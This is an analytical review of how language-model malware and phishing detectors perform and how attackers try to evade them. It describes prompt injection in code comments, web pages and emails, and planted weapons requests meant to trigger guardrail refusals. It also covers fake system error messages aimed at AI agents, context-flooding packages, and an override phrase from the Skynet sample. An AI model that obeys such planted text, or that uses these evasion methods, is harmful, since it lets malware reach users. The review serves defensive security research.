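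Cloudflare also writes that two advanced models were biased against Chinese and Arabic. Its table weakly supports this for one model, which had a detection rate of 79% with comments in either language and 75% with English comments. The other model's rates were 69% with Chinese comments, 67% with Arabic and 68% with English, which is no meaningful difference. The test used only deceptive comments, so it doesn't show whether models are more likely to flag harmless code if it has ordinary comments in Russian.

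With 1,000 or more comments, two of the advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare excluded malformed responses from its detection rates by comment share. A system that lets a script through whenever it can't read the verdict would miss these scripts, even though the model never classified them as safe.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis. This is easy and stops comments from influencing the verdict, but reassuring text elsewhere, such as in the program's data, can still influence it. The models also missed a third of the scripts before anyone added comments, and removing comments wouldn't help with those.

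The experiment included no benign scripts, so it could not measure the models' false positive rates. The model that detected 90% of the unaltered scripts may have been the best detector of the seven, or it may just have been more likely to flag any script, malicious or benign.

### Malicious code in very large files

File size lowered detection more than any other factor in Cloudflare's experiment. The detection rate for files over 3 MB was between 12 and 18%, depending on whether they contained no comments, one or 20. Many large scripts bundle libraries of legitimate code, and the malicious part may be only a few lines.

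A large file can cause a model to miss malicious code in two ways. Software may cut the malicious lines to fit the file into the context window, or the model may receive them but overlook them among thousands of harmless ones. Cloudflare reports examples of the second problem, but its results for the largest files can't distinguish between the two, because every file over 3 MB exceeded all the models' input limits, which ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB.

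Obfuscation makes the length problem worse because unusual strings of characters take up more tokens. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-line JavaScript program that grew from 6 tokens to 790 after obfuscation. It also describes a June 2026 attack on a popular npm package. The malicious file was 4.5 MB, long enough that many scanners would skip it, and contained an encoded list of more than 1.3 million numbers.

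The researchers, all affiliated with the package security company Socket, measured how often this happens. They scanned 512 large files from real npm packages with GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They tested each model in two kinds of scanner, one that makes a single call and one that works in several stages. The scanners analysed only 69 to 86% of the files, depending on the combination of model and scanner.

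CASHEWS is ordinary software that shortens a file before the model reads it. It undoes common encodings, separates bundled libraries from the rest, and looks for operations that malware often needs, such as sending data out. It then keeps the code that can affect those operations and abbreviates long names and values. With this step, the scanners analysed 99 to 100% of the files, and the share of malicious files they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. Scanning cost 35% less overall, including the extra processing. The median file took 30 seconds to prepare, which is acceptable for a registry scan but too slow for checking a file as someone opens it.

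MalTotal also gives the model selected excerpts of code. When Zhao and colleagues instead gave a model whole JavaScript repositories, it missed 16.3% of the malicious ones. They attribute the misses partly to irrelevant material. On 409 samples, processing whole repositories also took almost five times as many tokens as processing single files.

With either system, the model can't detect anything that the selection software leaves out. An attacker who knows the selection rules can write code that evades them, so a test should include attacks on the selection step as well as on the model.

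### Prompt injection on phishing pages

A phishing page can contain text that a visitor won't notice but a model will read. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, built fake login pages for ten well-known brands and added 25 messages in eight places, making 2,000 pages. Some messages gave the model a new role, some were meant to break its output format or provoke a refusal, and others claimed that the page had an innocent purpose, such as security training. Without the added text, all four models tested caught every page.

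With a short prompt asking only whether the page was phishing, the attacks succeeded on 40% of pages against GPT-5, 65% against Grok 4 Fast and Gemma 3 27B, and 85% against Llama 4 Maverick. False claims of an innocent purpose worked best, succeeding 58% of the time against GPT-5 and 97% against Grok. As in the malware test, text that gave the model an explanation worked better than text that gave it an order.

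A more detailed prompt, based on the one in ChatPhishDetector, cut GPT-5's rate to 10% but raised Grok's to 76%. The researchers then tested a defence system that marks everything from the page as untrusted, gives the model a list of the brand's real domains where one is available, and checks that the answer has the required format.

To test whether the results held on real pages, they added text to 25 phishing sites taken from the web, making nine versions of each. They also measured false alarms on 250 little-known genuine sites.

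| Model | Attacks that succeeded, short prompt | Attacks that succeeded, with defences | Genuine sites flagged, short prompt | Genuine sites flagged, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70% | 26% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 48% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 20% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The false positive rates make this test much more useful than the malware and script tests. For GPT-5, the defences stopped most attacks without visibly increasing false alarms, though the difference between 1.6% and 1.2% is a single site. Gemma's attack results improved similarly, but it also began flagging a quarter of genuine sites, so part of its apparent resistance came from flagging more sites of every kind.

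With the defences in place, 0.3% of attacks on the artificial pages got past GPT-5, compared with 9% on the real sites. The other three models did about as well or better on the real sites. The messages were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could practise against the detector might succeed more often.

Koide and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model fails to return a phishing verdict, including when it refuses or gives a malformed answer. This is reasonable for a system that lets a page through when the model refuses or gives a malformed answer. If the system blocks those pages instead, some of these attacks would fail, but the overall rates don't show how many.

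Text aimed at the model can also interfere with the brand check, in which the model names the brand and ordinary software checks the domain. In a small test with 40 screenshots, GPT-5 failed to name the correct brand in 12.5% of cases, and the other models in 2.5 to 5%. Some answers named organisations that existed only in the added text. A correct list of domains can't help if the system looks up the wrong brand, so the system needs a safe way to handle brands that aren't on the list.

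Putting the message only in the web address was less effective. With the short prompt, it succeeded in 20% of cases for GPT-5, 34% for Grok, 22% for Llama and 0% for Gemma.

The researchers searched real phishing sites for such attacks and found no clear examples. Scholten and Filar report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026) that attackers have since used this kind of text in real phishing emails.

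### Prompt injection in emails

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, the December 2025 email study, found a much smaller effect. The researchers added one direct instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. In a separate test, they had GPT-4o reword 189 phishing emails in professional language, then added six kinds of text to each, including instructions, false claims of authority and claims that the email was legitimate. The table shows the share of emails each model missed.

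| Model | Original emails with an instruction | Reworded emails, nothing added | Reworded emails with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3% | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 12.3% | 0% | 1.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude missed fewer of the reworded emails when the researchers added text aimed at the model, probably because the text itself was suspicious. Similarly, a very large number of comments raised detection for some models in Cloudflare's test.

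It's unclear how much of Grok's 12.3%, which looks like the most serious result, is due to the instruction, because the paper doesn't give a miss rate for the same 1,000 emails without it. Grok was only 88% accurate on the full balanced set these emails came from, so it may have missed many of them anyway. The paper's conclusion mentions attack success rates of 10 to 40%, but only one of its injection results is above 10%.

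The email and webpage results also differ because the email study left out responses without a clear verdict, while Koide and colleagues counted them as successful attacks. An attack that made a model refuse or ramble would therefore raise the success rate in the webpage study but be excluded from the email study.

All the emails in the injection tests were phishing, so the reported precision of 100% was automatic and the tests could not measure false alarms.

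### Keeping verified facts apart from the attacker's claims

A cover story in a file works when the detector accepts it as fact. An attacker can write any company name, version number or product description into a program. Telling the model to be sceptical helps, but the model still has to guess which statements are true. Ordinary software can check some of them and pass the results to the model separately.

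Digital signatures are the clearest example. Before releasing a program, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the matching public key to the publisher's name. The recipient's software recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if the signed contents have changed. An attacker can copy a company's name into a file but can't sign the file as that company without its secret key.

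Choi and colleagues propose checking the actual signature, comparing the name on the certificate with the company named in the file, and labelling each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. The model would then be told, for example, that a program contains a well-known company's name but has no valid signature from it. For Linux programs, software could check whether the file came from a trusted package source. The researchers didn't test any of this, because the software that prepared their file summaries couldn't produce such labels.

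Many honest developers don't sign their programs, so a missing signature is weak evidence of malware. Criminals also sometimes steal signing keys or obtain certificates through front companies. Even a valid signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, not that the file is harmless.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a related mistake, which is counting one claim several times. Several analysis tools may extract the same text from a program, so a single claim by the attacker can look like independent findings that agree. The paper proposes keeping a record of where each piece of evidence came from outside the model, where the model's answer can't change it. Before accepting a claim, software groups evidence with the same origin and counts it once.

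Santos-Grueiro tested this on 20 harmless programs with both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, for a total of 40 cases. Without grouping, the software accepted 23 of 40 false claims in the models' reports. With grouping, it accepted none and still accepted all 40 true claims used as a check. In a second test with three real analysis tools and 16 other programs, grouping reduced the number of false claims accepted from 32 of 32 to none, again with no loss of true claims.

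The study also tested text written to make the model propose an unsafe action. The model did so in 35 of 40 cases when the text was mixed in with the other input, and in 15 of 40 when the software marked the text as data. A separate permission check then blocked all 15 unsafe actions and allowed all 40 legitimate requests from the analyst.

This is good evidence for keeping such records outside the model, but it doesn't show how much they would improve malware detection. The programs were artificial, and the models wrote analysis reports instead of giving malicious or benign verdicts. The grouping also works only if the software can identify when two pieces of evidence have the same origin.

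A check is useful only if it is hard for an attacker to pass. An attacker can easily make an email's sender and link domains match, but faking the domain's age is much harder. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* describes a small test with ten especially difficult phishing emails in which the two domains matched. Even the best combination of model and prompt let most of them through, because the remaining checks relied on judgments about the email that an attacker could influence.

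## Evasion attempts found in real attacks

Attackers have put text aimed at AI scanners into working malware since at least January 2025. Some of these attempts come from groups aligned with North Korea and Russia. The investigators who found the attempts documented no case in which a deployed detector missed an attack because of the planted text. The best evidence that such text can work is a June 2026 test in which it stopped some models from giving any verdict.

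| Case | Reported | Attacker | Effect sought | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | June 2025 | Unknown | Benign verdict | Failed against the two models tested |
| Padded phishing emails | May 2026 | Unidentified scammers | Benign verdict | The finders did not see it work |
| Hades packages | June 2026 | Possibly TeamPCP | Refusal | A similar file blocked some models in a test |
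| macOS.Gaslight | June 2026 | North Korea-aligned | Aborted, shortened or refused analysis | No test reported |
| GuardBreaker | September 2026 | UAC-0099, Russia-aligned | Refusal | No success reported |

### Early attempts to get a clean verdict

The oldest example in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) is FRUITSHELL, a PowerShell script from January 2025 that gives an outsider control of a computer. It opens with a comment meant to persuade AI tools that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. Nothing in the script generates prime numbers, so the claim is unconvincing. Over the next 15 months, Cisco's threat research group Talos, which published the report, found the same comment word for word in nine more scripts from at least four attackers.

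Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the better-known Skynet as a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. It contains a direct instruction to forget all earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that there is no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the instruction and continued the analysis. The test covered only two models, but direct instructions also failed in the *ALIBI* malware experiment.

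Skynet may never have been meant for a serious attack. It looks for signs of a sandbox and sets up a hidden network connection, but it prints the data it collects instead of sending it anywhere. A Check Point consultant told The Stack that it was well below the standard of government hackers. Check Point presented Skynet as the first attempt of its kind, but FRUITSHELL is about five months older, so claims of a "first" in this field may mostly reflect when someone started looking for such attempts.

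In December 2025 Koi Security reported a malicious npm package that posed as a version of a popular code-checking tool and stole passwords and keys. The package contained a sentence assuring the reader that the code was legitimate and tested. Koi doesn't know whether this ever fooled a security tool. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads, but the planted sentence probably contributed little to that number. An automated scanner had flagged an earlier version in February 2024, but npm never removed the package, and the public vulnerability databases didn't flag the newer version that Koi examined.

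### Padding text in phishing emails

Traditional spam filters score an email partly by how many of its words are typical of spam. Spammers therefore dilute the suspicious words with harmless text that the recipient can't see. This hidden text might also make an email look ordinary to a language model.

In May 2026, two researchers at the email security company Sublime Security described phishing emails with large amounts of dull text hidden in their HTML. They found a few dozen cases in a week and did not see the trick work, according to IT Brew. Hackread covered the same analysis in *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, a headline that could easily lead readers to think the trick worked.

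Padding is common. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) counts more than a million phishing emails with hidden text between April and July, all promising gift cards or other shopping rewards. But Barracuda detected these emails, so the number doesn't measure how many got through. It also doesn't show how many senders were trying to evade language models, since padding was already useful against older filters.

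Microsoft (2026) searched emails for hidden instructions to AI systems, written in Unicode characters that don't appear on the screen. An early version of the search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same invisible characters. After Microsoft fixed that, matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026. The emails behind the rise were finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past filters, and they contained no hidden prompt for a model. Hidden text is therefore a reason to suspect an email, but poor evidence that the sender was targeting a model.

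Other emails leave less doubt. The phishing email that Scholten and Filar analysed combined text addressed to AI scanners with older tricks, such as a fake earlier conversation meant to make the message look like normal business.

In October 2026 Barracuda also reported phishing emails with hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the aim was to make the assistant present the email as genuine or urgent. The attack targets the assistant rather than a detector, and the email has to get past the filter first.

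### Packages that provoke a refusal

By June 2026 some attackers wanted the scanner to give no verdict at all. Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that spreads by itself. It steals developers' credentials and publishes infected versions of their packages. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) reports that on 8 June attackers used the worm to publish six malicious Python packages for biology research in under a minute. The main malicious file began with a 99-line comment, written like a classified briefing, that asked for help making biological and nuclear weapons. The malicious code came right after this comment, which has no effect when the file runs.

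Companies that offer language models often add a guardrail, which is separate software that checks the model's input and output and replaces the answer with a refusal if it detects prohibited content. Triggering the guardrail is easier for an attacker than getting the model to label malicious code as clean. A request for nuclear weapons may trigger it, however well the model understands the code. If the scanner then treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the malware gets through. In the Trident study, Google's content filter blocked three malware reports even though no attacker was trying to trigger it.

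Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested whether this works, using a Shai-Hulud file that began with similar text about weapons. (This is David Cohen of the security company JFrog, not the Cohen who proved that perfect virus detection is impossible.) Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis every time, in the chatbot, the programming interface and the coding agent. Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code.

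Cohen saw some of the blocked answers appear on screen before the guardrail deleted them. In these, the model had started listing what was wrong with the file, including the planted text, so a model better at recognising malware would not have helped. The test used only one file, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails.

The planted text doesn't have to come first if the guardrail checks the whole input at once. Putting it at the top helps against an agent that reads a file piece by piece, and would also help against a scanner that truncates long files. The file Raj describes was 5.4 MB, more than any model in Cloudflare's experiment could take in, so such a scanner might send the model all of the planted text but only part of the malicious code.

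Investigators disagree about what the text in the Python packages said. According to SC Media, the security company Socket thought it was probably meant to cause a refusal, and OSV's public advisory, *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), gives the same explanation. StepSecurity (2026) instead describes an instruction to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. StepSecurity and Raj examined the same version of one package, ensmallen, so a difference in packages is unlikely to explain the disagreement. They also disagree about which part of the package starts the malware. Security companies publish quickly during an attack, and some details may be wrong. Raj's account of the text is more convincing because it is specific and matches what Socket found.

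It is also unclear who was responsible. OSV names TeamPCP, the group behind the earlier waves of Shai-Hulud. But on 12 May TeamPCP had published the worm's complete source code and offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built with it. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) therefore treats the authorship of anything after that date as less certain.

Despite the planted text, the packages were all in quarantine within 30 minutes, after Endor Labs, where Raj works, reported them to PyPI. But stolen data started arriving in the attacker's GitHub account within 20 minutes of publication. In an attack this fast, a refusal that delays the verdict by a few minutes can help the attacker, even if another tool catches the malware later.

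Triggering a refusal does not help attackers evade detectors that don't use a language model. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes Socket's view that the trick is practical against simple systems that rely on a model first, but that signatures and behavioural rules still work. The text is also easy to spot, since very few legitimate packages contain requests about nuclear weapons. Cohen recommends treating any attempt to manipulate the scanner as a warning sign in itself.

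### Fake error messages in macOS.Gaslight

Another way to stop an analysis is to fake errors in the model's own tools. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a backdoor for Apple computers that steals browser data, saved passwords and command histories. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired access tokens, a full disk, a lack of memory, repeated failures and security problems in the analysis itself. SentinelLABS believes the messages are meant to make an AI agent abort the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

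The messages also imitate the markers that analysis software puts around untrusted text. A model might mistake the fake messages for output from its own system, especially if it is an agent that regularly receives real error messages. Software can counter this by removing or changing any copies of its markers in the file before the model reads it, but developers have to anticipate this.

SentinelLABS attributes the backdoor to a North Korea-aligned group with high confidence, partly because Apple's malware scanner places it in a family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korea. The researchers don't report testing the messages on a model. On 23 June 2026, a month after someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal, none of the static engines there flagged it. The messages don't explain the missed detections, because they target AI agents that analyse a file and report on it.

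### GuardBreaker in Ukraine

In September 2026, ESET reported a much simpler attempt that it had found in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The attackers used a script to install a program that downloads further malware, and they included a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment in the script. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and concluded that its purpose was to make an AI scanner stop before it reached the malicious code.

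ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy organisations. The group has broken into networks and passed suitable targets to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. So unlike Skynet, the script was probably a real attempt at evasion by experienced attackers.

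ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That may be right, as the group has checked for common analysis tools in other attacks. But a comment is easy to add, and the attackers may have included it without knowing anything about the target's defences. ESET doesn't report that any scanner refused to analyse the script.

ESET also mentions an npm package designed to fill the model's context window. Its main file repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. As with any very large file, the scanner may never reach that code, so the trick doesn't depend on triggering the model's guardrails or deceiving it.

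### Why success rates are unknown

These cases are good evidence of intent. Comments addressed to AI tools do nothing when a program runs, so the attackers must have added them for whoever or whatever reads the code. The copied FRUITSHELL comment also shows that attackers borrow the idea from one another.

The cases can't show how often the attempts succeed. If planted text fools a scanner and nobody looks at the file again, investigators are unlikely to find out. They mostly learn about files that another method caught or that someone uploaded to a public service. Talos searches for this kind of text and collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026, but that count depends on what its search can recognise as well as on what attackers do.

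Talos also tested the techniques, and the most effective ones influenced the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This is the most useful published figure for text from real malware, but it comes from Talos's own tests and covers only those techniques, so a security team can't use it to estimate how often its own scanner would fail.

Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it has to be in plain text. This is convincing for commands and requests for weapons, but less so for a good cover story, which can read just like the description of an ordinary product. A search for such stories would also match a lot of legitimate software, and Talos's collection may contain few of them for that reason.

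Almost all of these reports come from companies that sell security products. Koi's report ends by offering a demonstration of its scanner, and ESET's recommends the kind of layered protection that ESET sells. Such companies can benefit from publicising a new threat and have little reason to publish a long list of failed attempts. The negative findings from Check Point and Sublime are therefore more credible, because a successful attack would have made a better story for both.

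## What detectors in service have caught, missed and wrongly flagged

Language-model detectors at Microsoft and VirusTotal have caught real malware that other tools missed. The companies have published few error rates, and in those few the detectors missed from about a sixth to three-quarters of malicious items.

### Project Ire

Project Ire is a Microsoft agent that reverse engineers a compiled program to work out what it does, then classifies it as malicious or benign. It gets no information about where the file came from. Microsoft announced the prototype in August 2025, in *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, without naming the language models it uses.

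An analysis starts with ordinary tools that identify the file's type and structure and map the orders in which its code can run. The language model then examines the program function by function, using decompilers, sandboxes and other tools, and summarises the important functions. Each result goes into a log called the chain of evidence, so an analyst can trace a claim in the final report back to the code behind it.

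Ire can also run a validator, which checks the claims in Ire's report against this log and draws on statements that Microsoft's malware experts wrote. In one test, Ire correctly found that a program shut down antivirus software, but it took another function for a defence against analysis. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and the final report presents it as unconfirmed. Such a check can remove claims that lack evidence but can't find malicious code that the agent never examined, so it does more to prevent false alarms than misses.

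Microsoft first tested Ire on Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the benign ones from Windows Update. Ire caught 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones. Its precision, the share of flagged drivers that were malicious, was 98%. These figures imply that roughly half of the test drivers were malicious. If only 1% had been, precision would have been about 30%. Some of these well-known malicious drivers may also have been in the models' training data.

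The harder test used nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review because none of Microsoft's automated tools could classify them. All were newer than the models' training data. Precision was 0.89, recall was 0.26 and the false positive rate was 4%.

Microsoft doesn't report how many of these files were malicious, but Bayes' rule gives an estimate. The odds that a flagged file is malicious equal the odds for any file in the set, multiplied by recall and divided by the false positive rate. Turning this around gives the prevalence π:

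π / (1 − π) = (0.89 / 0.11) × (0.04 / 0.26) ≈ 1.24, so π ≈ 0.55

About 55% of the files were therefore malicious, or between 50 and 60% allowing for rounding in the published figures. Out of 4,000 files, Ire would have flagged about 580 malicious and 70 benign ones, and missed about 1,640 malicious ones. Of the files it didn't flag, 49% would have been malicious.

If only 1% of files were malicious and Ire's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 6%, though both rates would probably differ on ordinary files. The 89% precision is still a fair figure for the queue Microsoft tested, and an expert could sensibly start with the files Ire flagged there.

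According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, the agent follows Microsoft's public criteria, which have separate categories for potentially unwanted applications and tampering software. Microsoft also doesn't explain whether files in those categories counted as malicious in the tests.

Ire's later published results are individual catches. In *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, Microsoft describes a variant of a known Windows backdoor. One of 72 engines on VirusTotal flagged the variant on 28 May 2026. Ire classified it as malicious in a single run, using only decompiler-based tools. A week later, 7 of 70 engines flagged it, including Microsoft's own.

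One function in this file had a name that suggested a network driver, although it only made the malware start at login. Ire reported the name as suspicious without concluding that the program intercepted network traffic. This is a good sign, since a misleading name can disguise what code does. But the researchers had found the file by searching for samples that behaved like the known backdoor, so they already had good reason to suspect it. One such detection doesn't show how often Ire misses malware or flags harmless files.

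Microsoft's *Project Ire* page gives the results for drivers but omits the weaker results for the hard files. It still describes the Microsoft Defender version as something that "will ship".

### VirusTotal's one-day test

VirusTotal has used its language-model detector, Code Insight, on uploaded files since 2023. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a test on all 9,981 Apple programs that first reached the service on 18 October 2025. Software extracted the most informative parts of each program, such as imported functions, readable text and summaries of selected functions. Google's Gemini then assessed the extract in a single call, without access to any antivirus results.

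Code Insight flagged 164 programs. At least one antivirus engine flagged 67.

The clearest benefit was exposing false alarms. Microsoft's engine had mistakenly flagged 30 of the 67 programs, which were harmless. Microsoft confirmed and fixed the errors on 31 October. ClamAV, an open-source engine, had flagged another three as cracked software. That label was correct under ClamAV's policy, but the files did nothing inherently malicious.

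Code Insight also found malware that no engine had flagged. One Mac program downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server and sent stolen data back. Eleven engines had flagged it by 28 October. Another file, presented as a way to unlock paid features in Adobe Lightroom on modified iPhones, also displayed a fake login prompt to steal Adobe passwords. Still no engine had flagged it by 3 November. Manual analysis confirmed both cases.

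Code Insight wrongly flagged at least one legitimate file, a component of the decompiler Hopper. The component keeps a connection open and accepts commands, much as a backdoor does. Code Insight described this behaviour accurately but reached the wrong verdict because it analysed the file in isolation. Many of the other files it flagged were adware, tools for generating pirated licence keys, or programs with excessive privileges. Whether those flags count as correct depends on what an organisation wants to block.

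These results aren't enough to calculate precision or recall. Precision requires the number of correct flags among the 164, but Quintero and colleagues give only examples and the judgment that most findings were technically sound. Recall also requires the number of malicious files among the other 9,817. Nobody reported checking those files, apart from the disputed antivirus detections, and the comparison would not reveal malware that both Code Insight and the engines missed.

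The 164 flagged files made up 1.6% of the total. Even if every flag was wrong, the false positive rate was at most about 1.6%, unless a large share of the unflagged files were malware. That is well below the 8.8% that Saul and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Pro on sandbox reports.

Quintero and colleagues write that Code Insight found nearly 100 programs that the engines had missed, but that number also looks wrong. It is about the difference between Code Insight's 164 flags and the engines' 67, and that subtraction works only if Code Insight flagged all 67 files that the engines did. If it cleared the 33 disputed files, as the article implies, the two sides agreed on at most 34, and at least 130 of Code Insight's flags were on files that no engine had flagged. The article doesn't include a count of how many of those files were malicious.

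### What mail providers report

Microsoft added language models to its email filter in 2024 to catch business email compromise. Chitrakar (2024), in *Microsoft Ignite*, reports 99.995% accuracy and says the language model alone blocks 140,000 of these emails a day. A model for other phishing followed in April 2025. Cohen (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*, reports that it is 99.9998% accurate and blocks a million emails a day.

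Neither article defines accuracy. If it means the share of blocked emails that were malicious, the two models wrongly blocked only about seven and two emails a day, respectively, which would be very good. If it means the share of all emails judged correctly, the figures are much less impressive, because a filter that blocked nothing would also reach 99.995% if one email in 20,000 were business fraud. Under either definition, the articles don't show how much phishing the models miss.

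Customers can't easily measure the new model's effect themselves. A reader commenting under the second article asked whether emails it blocks are marked, so that an organisation could assess its effect. According to Microsoft's documentation, large language models, small language models and other machine learning classify email together, which makes it hard to attribute a correct or wrong verdict to any one of them.

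In *Email scams surge over the holiday* (December 2024), Google credits a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam with blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Google gives no false positive rate, so the filter may have blocked more spam only by treating all email more strictly. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier, but Google attributes that drop to all of the year's new security features.

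Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* describes adding Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's computer, to Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode. Google says users of this mode are twice as safe from scams as users of the standard one. That figure compares the two modes as a whole, so it doesn't isolate what the model adds.

Cisco gives no comparable figure in its description of its language-model-assisted filter. The filter gives each email a maliciousness grade and a confidence level, and blocks it as business email compromise only if both are high. This rule trades more misses for fewer false alarms.

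### Legitimate mail in quarantine

One bad update to a mail filter can cause the same error for a great many customers at once, and an average false positive rate doesn't show this. Microsoft has had several such incidents.

| When | What the filter did | Reported cause | Was a language model involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, for over two weeks | Treated legitimate email as phishing | A change involving domain creation dates | None reported |
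| 22–24 April 2025 | Marked Adobe emails as spam | A machine-learning model | Type of model not stated |
| 25 April–1 May 2025 | Marked emails from Gmail accounts as spam | A machine-learning model | Type of model not stated |
| September 2025 | Blocked safe links and quarantined some email | Anti-spam detection that misjudged web addresses nested inside others | None reported |
| 5–12 February 2026 | Quarantined legitimate email as phishing | An updated rule for web addresses | No |

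The 2024 incident is described in IBTimes UK's *What Is Phishing?*. Cyber Security News covered the September 2025 incident and reported that the faulty detection also blocked links in Microsoft Teams. The source for the February 2026 incident is a copy of Microsoft's notice, *EX1227432* (2026). That incident lasted seven and a half days, and in the notice Microsoft describes its scale only as "some users".

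The two incidents of April 2025 come closest to a language-model failure. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that the first lasted about two days and involved emails containing Adobe web addresses. In the second, the Gmail case, Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Digitpatrox that its model had flagged legitimate emails because they resembled ones used in spam attacks. Microsoft ended the incident by returning to the previous version of the model. Digitpatrox reports that the emails went to the junk folder, where recipients can look, while BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that they were quarantined.

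Microsoft had also started using its new language model to detect phishing that April. The timing suggests a connection but proves little, because the faulty models marked emails as spam and Microsoft never linked them to the new one.

TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* describes a failure in which Gmail put warnings on emails from trusted senders and sorted promotions into the main inbox. The article does not attribute the failure to a language model. The 1.8 billion in the headline seems to be Gmail's total number of users, not the number who saw a wrong warning.

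None of the incidents documented here was clearly caused by a language model. They show that simple rules can also cause long outages, and that being able to restore an earlier version quickly is very important.

### A randomised trial of phishing triage

The best evidence on a deployed product comes from a trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which classifies emails that employees have reported. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real reported emails. One group worked without the agent. The second saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the same order but didn't know that an agent had produced it.

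The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono reversed its verdict on some emails and attached plausible explanations to give the analysts mistakes to catch. Each queue contained one false alarm and one missed threat created this way, which gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%.

Bono writes that 80% is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large random samples. This figure is more useful than the mail filter's accuracy figures. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 120 are malicious, about the proportion in the sample. At 80%, the agent would flag 96 of the malicious emails and 24 harmless ones. It would close the other 880 as harmless, including 24 real threats.

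In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming the agent made no mistakes. With 80% precision and recall, they found 5 times as many, or 3.1 times as many if 20% of the emails were malicious. Most of the gain came from not having to read emails the agent had cleared, and the remaining 13 to 22% came from its verdicts and explanations.

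Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, reports this result as "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", omitting "per minute". That claim can't be true, because the analysts without the agent already caught 79% of the malicious emails. Microsoft reports a more modest benefit at one customer, St. Luke's University Health Network, where the agent saves analysts more than 200 hours a month.

The data leave open whether the gains reduced protection, although Bono concludes that they did not. With the agent at 80%, analysts and agent together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts alone. After an adjustment for experience, the gap was four percentage points and not statistically significant. But the trial was designed to check whether recall stayed within about three points of manual work, and a non-significant result from a small trial can't establish that. Precision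 rose from 42% to 88%, because unaided analysts wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails.

### When analysts believe the verdict

The trial's invented mistakes show how a wrong verdict affects the person reading it.

| The agent's verdict | Analysts' error | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | Judged the email harmless | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious, wrongly | Judged the email malicious | 48% | 54% |
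| Harmless, correctly | Judged the email malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, wrongly | Judged the email harmless | 17% | 46% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a phishing email, analysts were almost three times as likely to miss it, even though Bono had told them that about 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong. The effect could be larger in real work, because the agent had originally caught these emails, and one that the agent actually misses may also be harder for a person to recognise.

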